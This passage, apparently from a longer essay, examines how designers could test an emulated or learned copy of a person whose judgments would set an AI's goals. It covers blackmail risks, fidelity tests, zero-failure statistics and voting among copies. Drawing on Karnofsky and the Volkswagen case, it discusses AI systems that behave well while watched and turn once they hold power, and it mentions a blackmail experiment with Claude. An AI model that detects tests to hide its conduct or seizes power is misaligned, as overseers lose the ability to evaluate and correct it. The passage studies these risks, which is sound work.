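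A compromise would be for the copy to settle the moral questions first and consider the AI only when checking how to express its conclusions. The copy could also reason about maximisers in general, without predicting how this particular AI would respond to being predicted. For instance, it could prove that any AI with a certain goal would leave people alive. That would give the outer AI less influence, because a general proof does not depend on one AI's policy. But the copy may not be able to prove much, and after a century of failed proofs it would be tempted to simulate the AI instead.

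### Threats that need no messenger

*An argument against indirect normativity*, a later forum post, mentions a further objection that Christiano considered serious. The post does not explain the objection because the forum had banned discussion of "basilisks", arguments that supposedly endanger people who think about them. In the best-known one, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

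The replies discuss blackmail, which could affect Ruth's copy even in a sealed room. The copy has centuries to imagine what might exist outside, and it could conclude that some powerful agent may torment a million simulated people unless her utility function gives that agent what it wants. Nobody would have to deliver the threat, because the copy could work out for itself who might make one and what they would demand.

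One participant wrote that blackmail could let a distant attacker take over any AI whose designers had not prepared for it, whether or not they had defined its goal indirectly, and that nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which blackmail doesn't occur. Another doubted that blackmail differs in principle from hard bargaining, and thought the people used to define the goal could notice the danger as easily as anyone today and refuse to bargain until they were ready. This reply is reasonable if the copy notices the danger before its own reasoning exposes it to blackmail.

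The usual defence against blackmail is a policy of never giving in. Suppose the blackmailer loses 1 unit by carrying out a threat and gains 100 if the threat succeeds. If it thinks Ruth's copy will yield with probability y, and it would have to carry out the threat whenever she refused, its expected gain from threatening her is 100y − (1 − y), which is positive whenever y is above about 1%. So a copy that would usually refuse is still worth threatening, and the policy works only for someone who is almost certain to refuse.

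Ruth could adopt the policy before the scan, while she is calm and can discuss it with friends. Designers could also prefer someone who has refused threats even when she suffered for it. But compassionate people find it hardest to refuse when others would suffer, and Ruth was presumably chosen partly for her compassion. The copy would also have to recognise the threat. "A million people will suffer unless you change your answer" could be blackmail or a correct moral objection to the answer, and the copy would have only its own reasoning to distinguish them.

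## Testing a copy before relying on it

Before an AI acts on an answer from a copy of Ruth, designers would want to know how the copy makes judgments. If the scan will destroy her brain, they have to test Ruth first and keep her results for comparison. They also have to decide which differences between Ruth and the copy matter, and how much a good result shows about situations they haven't tested.

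### What to measure in an emulation

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match the real person's. They propose testing both the simulated neurons and the emulated person's behaviour. Engineers would compare how often the neurons fire, how the intervals between impulses vary and how strongly the neurons' activity is correlated.

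To test behaviour, researchers would give the emulation standard tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding, and ask it about personal memories. In one memory test, people watch a series of letters and respond whenever a letter matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The emulation should match the original person, so it should be dyslexic if they were.

The results would guide engineering decisions. Halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computation, but overly long steps can make simulated neurons fire in unison when real ones would not. Memories could be lost if the software misses synapses, so builders must decide how much computing power to use to find them. Linssen and Koene would look for the highest fidelity that a given budget allows.

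That requires combining many test scores, and they know of no agreed way to do it. Suppose one design reproduces Ruth's memories almost perfectly but her moral judgements less well, and another does the reverse. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation might choose the first, while the designers of a value proxy should choose the second. Most of the proposed tests measure abilities, so these designers would have to add many moral questions.

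Linssen and Koene think a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient. They also expect uploading itself to change a person's personality, desires and goals, and suggest testing the copy directly after the procedure. Copying errors are easier to identify then, because the copy has had little time to be changed by its new situation. But tests done that early can't show what the copy will be like after three hundred years.

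### How often people agree with themselves

As in the survey studies, the baseline for a copy is how often Ruth would give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time in clear cases and about 10–18% of the time in contested ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed at average rates of 6–20%, with more changes in harder cases.

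If Ruth chooses patient A 86% of the time, even a perfect copy would disagree with her about 24% of the time, so finding a real difference takes many answers. If the copy chose patient A only 76% of the time, designers would need about 240 answers each from Ruth and the copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. They could restart the copy from the same saved state for every question, so that it never remembered its earlier answers, but Ruth would remember hers and might repeat them to be consistent. Her mood would also vary from day to day, whereas every restarted copy would begin in the same mood, so even a perfect copy might seem steadier than she is.

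Clear cases, where nearly everyone agrees, need fewer repetitions because a few unusual answers would suggest an error. But a model of the average person would also pass these tests.

Designers also have to decide which of Ruth's answers the copy should match if she changes her mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants seemed to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, while others changed their decisions more randomly. The copy should match changes that come from reflection rather than tiredness, but a list of choices doesn't always show the difference, so designers would have to ask Ruth for her reasons as well.

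### What a clean record proves

Suppose the copy passes n independent tests, and let p be its chance of failing any one of them. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If a copy passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 tests without a failure, designers could be 95% confident that the copy's failure rate was below about 1%.

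This is an upper limit, not a best estimate. After the tests, two common ways of representing complete prior ignorance give average estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such starting points can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever information is available. So if designers have good reason to think that a scan captured everything relevant, 300 clean tests should make them more confident in an emulation than in a learned model with the same results.

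The rule also assumes that examiners notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a medical study found no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If examiners would notice only half of the copy's failures, the limit after 300 clean tests is 3/(0.5 × 300), or 2%.

Even a 1% failure rate is high for an answer that could determine humanity's future. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a requirement that passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Running many copies at once could save time, but designers would still need a very large number of different questions. The paper cites data on some large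 computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

If a copy fails a test and the designers repair it, the repair may introduce a new fault. The earlier tests were all run on the unrepaired version, so the designers would have to start testing again.

The limit applies only to the kinds of situations tested, however many tests the copy passes. Littlewood and Strigini write that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, partly addresses this by adjusting the limit according to how often each part of the program runs in the new use. Suppose one part ran in only 3 of the 300 tests but will run every time in the new use. Three clean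 tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, so they give little reassurance about that part. This approach is harder to apply to a brain or a neural network, where the same parts contribute to many different judgements and a failure may come from an unusual combination of them.

Designers can draw 300 kidney questions at random from a large collection, but they have no collection of cases in which a copied person decided what a powerful AI should value, because nobody has ever been in that position.

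### The King Lear problem

In Shakespeare's play, King Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and discovers that they despise him once he has no power over them. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, uses the name "the King Lear problem" because it is hard to predict how people will behave once they have power over you from how they behave before they have it. Karnofsky is mainly concerned with AI systems that behave well as long as people can modify them or shut them down.

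Karnofsky uses Volkswagen to show how a test can mislead. The company programmed cars to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory testing, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and working out how the software recognised a test. Researchers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to overpower humanity, and they may not understand its workings well enough to find a mechanism that recognises tests.

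Lear's daughters were pretending, but Ruth's copy could be sincere in every test and still change once it had great influence, for the reasons in the last section. Karnofsky suggests that if researchers could be sure an AI was not deceiving them, they could ask it what it would do with power. An honest answer from a person isn't enough, because people can be wrong about what they would do.

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, showed how badly people can mispredict what others will do. In the experiment already described, participants could spend up to £20 to protect another person from electric shocks. Of 88 people surveyed, 74% expected participants to inflict less harm when the choice was real than when they only imagined it. But the 20 participants who believed the choice was real kept £12.52 on average, compared with £1.53 for the 26 who imagined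 it. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* suggests that people probably don't realise that their own judgements would differ in this way either.

Karnofsky also suggests simulating opportunities to seize power and penalising the AI for taking them. This might make an ordinary AI safer, but training Ruth's copy this way would make it less like Ruth. Designers could reject a copy that behaved badly, but if they also rejected every copy whose moral conclusions they disliked, they would be choosing the AI's values themselves.

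### Getting closer to the proxy situation

Before the scan, Ruth could go through a small version of the proxy situation. The designers might tell her that her conclusions would decide how a large foundation spent its money, and she would then spend a month in a quiet room with a terminal. Comparing her answers there with her everyday ones would show the part of the situation effect that appears within a month. If the copy then spent the same month in a simulated room, differences between its answers and hers would show copying errors under those conditions. Neither comparison would detect changes that take decades, or that only much greater influence would cause.

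A staged test also has to be convincing. FeldmanHall and colleagues introduced each participant to the supposed victim, gave the participant a sample shock and showed prerecorded films of the victim's hand as if they were live. They still had to exclude four people who seriously doubted the set-up. Ruth would be harder to fool, because she would know the designers were considering her and would expect tests. The designers should also record many choices, since *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that single observations of moral behaviour contain a lot of measurement error.

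With an emulation, designers could stage many more situations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines them testing copies exhaustively, watching how they behave in such situations and inspecting the emulation software directly. All the copies would start from one saved state with the same motives, so what designers learned about some would apply to the others. Shulman also suggests deleting copies after a limited time, before their values can change. Tests are most informative for a scheme that uses each copy only briefly, such as Christiano's tree of day-long consultations, because no copy then runs longer than the ones tested. However, repeatedly deceiving and erasing copies is close to what Bradley and Saad object to in the case of Emma.

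#### Telling copies different things

Designers could tell half the copies that their answer will define an AI's goal and the other half that it is for practice. The copies would be identical until then, so apart from chance, any difference in their answers would come from what the designers told them. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second favoured future generations, believing that the answer matters would appear to raise support by 20 percentage points.

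This comparison isolates the effect of one belief better than the experiment with Claude and the blackmailed executive, in which the researchers did not assign the belief at random. The comparison doesn't show which group is closer to what Ruth would conclude after good reflection. It also can't detect anything that affects both groups equally, including loneliness in the room and most copying errors. If the scan lost Ruth's concern for animals, both groups would lack it. A small difference might only mean that the copies didn't believe what the designers told them.

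Designers could avoid the deception by running a thousand copies in identical rooms and truthfully telling each one that one of the thousand answers, picked at random, will be used. Each copy would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the AI's goal. If ten of them recommended something monstrous, the designers would learn this before relying on any of them. Even if all thousand preferred a world of quiet scholars, the designers wouldn't know whether the biological Ruth would have agreed, because they can't put her in that room. The method also works only for copies that someone can run, which excludes the copy in Christiano's room with an unlimited computer.

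#### Raising the stakes by degrees

The designers could let the copy decide how to spend $1,000, then $10,000, and so on, and stop if its behaviour worsened. Suppose the copy has a 0.1% chance of abusing its position in each test at $1,000, and this chance doubles whenever the stakes rise tenfold. In 300 tests at $1,000, the designers would probably see no abuse. In 300 tests at $100 million, where the chance is 3.2%, they would expect about ten cases.

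The shock experiment gives some support for making tests gradually more realistic, since adding detail moved imagined choices closer to real ones. Partly realistic tests can therefore show which way behaviour is changing.

Raising the stakes would not detect a sudden change at an untested level, or a copy that was waiting for such a level. It would also be expensive. Three hundred real tests at $100 million each would involve $30 billion, so designers might be able to run only one. One test without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

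#### Asking the original to review the answer

If Ruth is still alive, she can read the copy's conclusions and reasons and say whether she accepts them. This comes closest to the standard in the first section, which is whether she would reject a change after seeing how it arose. She might notice that the copy had forgotten a principle she cares about, which would suggest a copying error. Or she might notice that loneliness had made it bitter, which would be an unwanted situation effect.

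The designers can check how carefully she reads by inserting errors into some of the reports. If she finds 16 out of 20, she probably misses about a fifth of similar errors. They could also give her the same report again months later to see how much her verdict varies.

The original person would still miss mistakes she shares with the copy, and she might accept a bad conclusion because the copy knew how to persuade her. After the copy has studied for three hundred years, its reasons may also be too difficult for her to follow. If the scan destroyed her brain, the designers would have to use a fresh copy as the judge, and it might not notice the effects of copying errors it shared with the first copy.

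### Agreement among several judges

Instead of relying on one copy, designers could ask five and follow the majority. If each judge has a 10% chance of being wrong and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9%. But if the judges are five copies of Ruth and the mistake comes from something in Ruth, they will all make it together. The majority will then be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single copy.

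Most cases would fall between these two. Each judge's error rate stays at 10% throughout the table below, but some of those errors come from a mistake that all five share.

| Chance of a mistake that all five share | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

More copies would not help with the errors they all share. Engineers face the same problem when they install several identical computers. Littlewood and Strigini point out that redundancy can make a reliable system from unreliable components, but that the usual calculations ignore design faults. If one computer has a design fault, the identical ones have it too.

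Voting among copies still helps reduce random variation. If Ruth departs from her usual answer 14% of the time in a contested case, the majority of five independent runs would do so only about 2% of the time. The vote is a more reliable measure of what Ruth usually thinks, whether or not she is right.

Designers could check for copying errors by building both an emulation and a learned model of Ruth and comparing them. The two methods would probably fail in different ways, so agreement between the copies would be some evidence that both were accurate. It would not show that Ruth herself would judge well in the room.

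Copies of different people help more with that problem, because people with different temperaments and experiences are less likely to share blind spots. But their mistakes would not be fully independent, because the copies would live in the same kind of room and hear the same explanation of their task, and learned models of them might all run on one language model. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini recall that arguments from diversity, like the other arguments they had examined, ran into limits as the required reliability rose.

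Different people also disagree for reasons other than error. The next table uses three contested kidney cases from Boerstler and colleagues' second study. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages in the first two, assuming that each panel member answers independently.

| All participants' answers | One person gives their usual answer | Two panels of five copies of that person disagree | Two panels of five different people disagree |
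|---|---|---|---|
| 53% to 47% | 86% | 4% | 49% |
| 63% to 37% | 86% | 4% | 39% |
| 72% to 28% | 88% | 3% | 24% |

In the most evenly divided case, a second panel of five different people would overturn the first panel's decision about half the time. Copies of one person would be far more consistent, but only because they would keep giving that person's opinion. The calculation for five independent judges assumes that each is usually right. If people disagree because they have different values, the majority decision may reflect only who happened to be on the panel.

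The designers could use a larger panel, which would at least represent the wider population more accurately, or let the AI act only where the judges agree. Requiring unanimity protects well against independent mistakes. If five judges each answer two-option questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will all be wrong on only one question in 100,000, but they will disagree on 41% of questions. In the most evenly divided kidney case, five different people would agree only about 6% of the time, and when they disagreed, someone would still have to decide who gets the kidney.
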